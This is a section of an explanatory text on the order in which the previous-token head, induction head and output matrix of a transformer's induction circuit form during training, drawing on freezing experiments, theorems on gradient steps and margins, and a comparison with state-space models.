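### The order in which the parts of an induction circuit form

Bietti and colleagues studied how a transformer learns both halves of the circuit. They simplified a two-layer model by freezing its embeddings and several other matrices at random values, which left three main parts to learn: the previous-token head, the induction head, and an output matrix that turns the retrieved token into a prediction. Information passes through the parts in that order, but the model learned them in roughly the reverse order.

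When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 training steps, neither attention head learned anything. The output matrix could learn the right associations while both heads still spread their attention evenly, because the right answer always appears earlier in the sequence, while other tokens are no more common than usual. Once the output matrix is in place, attending to the right token improves the prediction, which gives the heads a training signal. The induction head was easier to train with the previous-token head frozen than the other way round, but training them together worked even better. When all parts were trained at once, the model learned general letter-pair statistics before it completed the circuit.

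Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps, one on each part in this reverse order, are enough to produce the circuit in a simplified setting with unlimited data. The theorem fixes the order of the steps in advance, so it doesn't show that ordinary training has to follow that order. The freezing experiments are better evidence for that claim.

In ordinary transformers trained on the random-vector task from Gonon and colleagues, the scores of the previous-token head and the induction head rose together, just as the loss dropped, and then stayed high. This is compatible with the reverse order, because the scores measure only where the heads attend and would not detect an output matrix learned earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) finds that early in training, first-layer heads reduce the loss directly, but by the end they no longer do, so the induction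 circuit seems to replace a cruder method.

Gonon and colleagues also connect induction to margins. In a simplified attention model without a weight penalty, they prove that if gradient descent drives the loss to zero, and some technical conditions hold, the attention weights keep growing in the direction that best separates the matching token from the others, so attention increasingly concentrates on the match. The theorem describes which solution a successful training run approaches but doesn't guarantee that a run will succeed.

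State-space models did substantially worse than transformers on the same benchmark with similar budgets. That comparison can't show whether the state-space models were unable to represent a good solution or whether training failed to find one they could represent.
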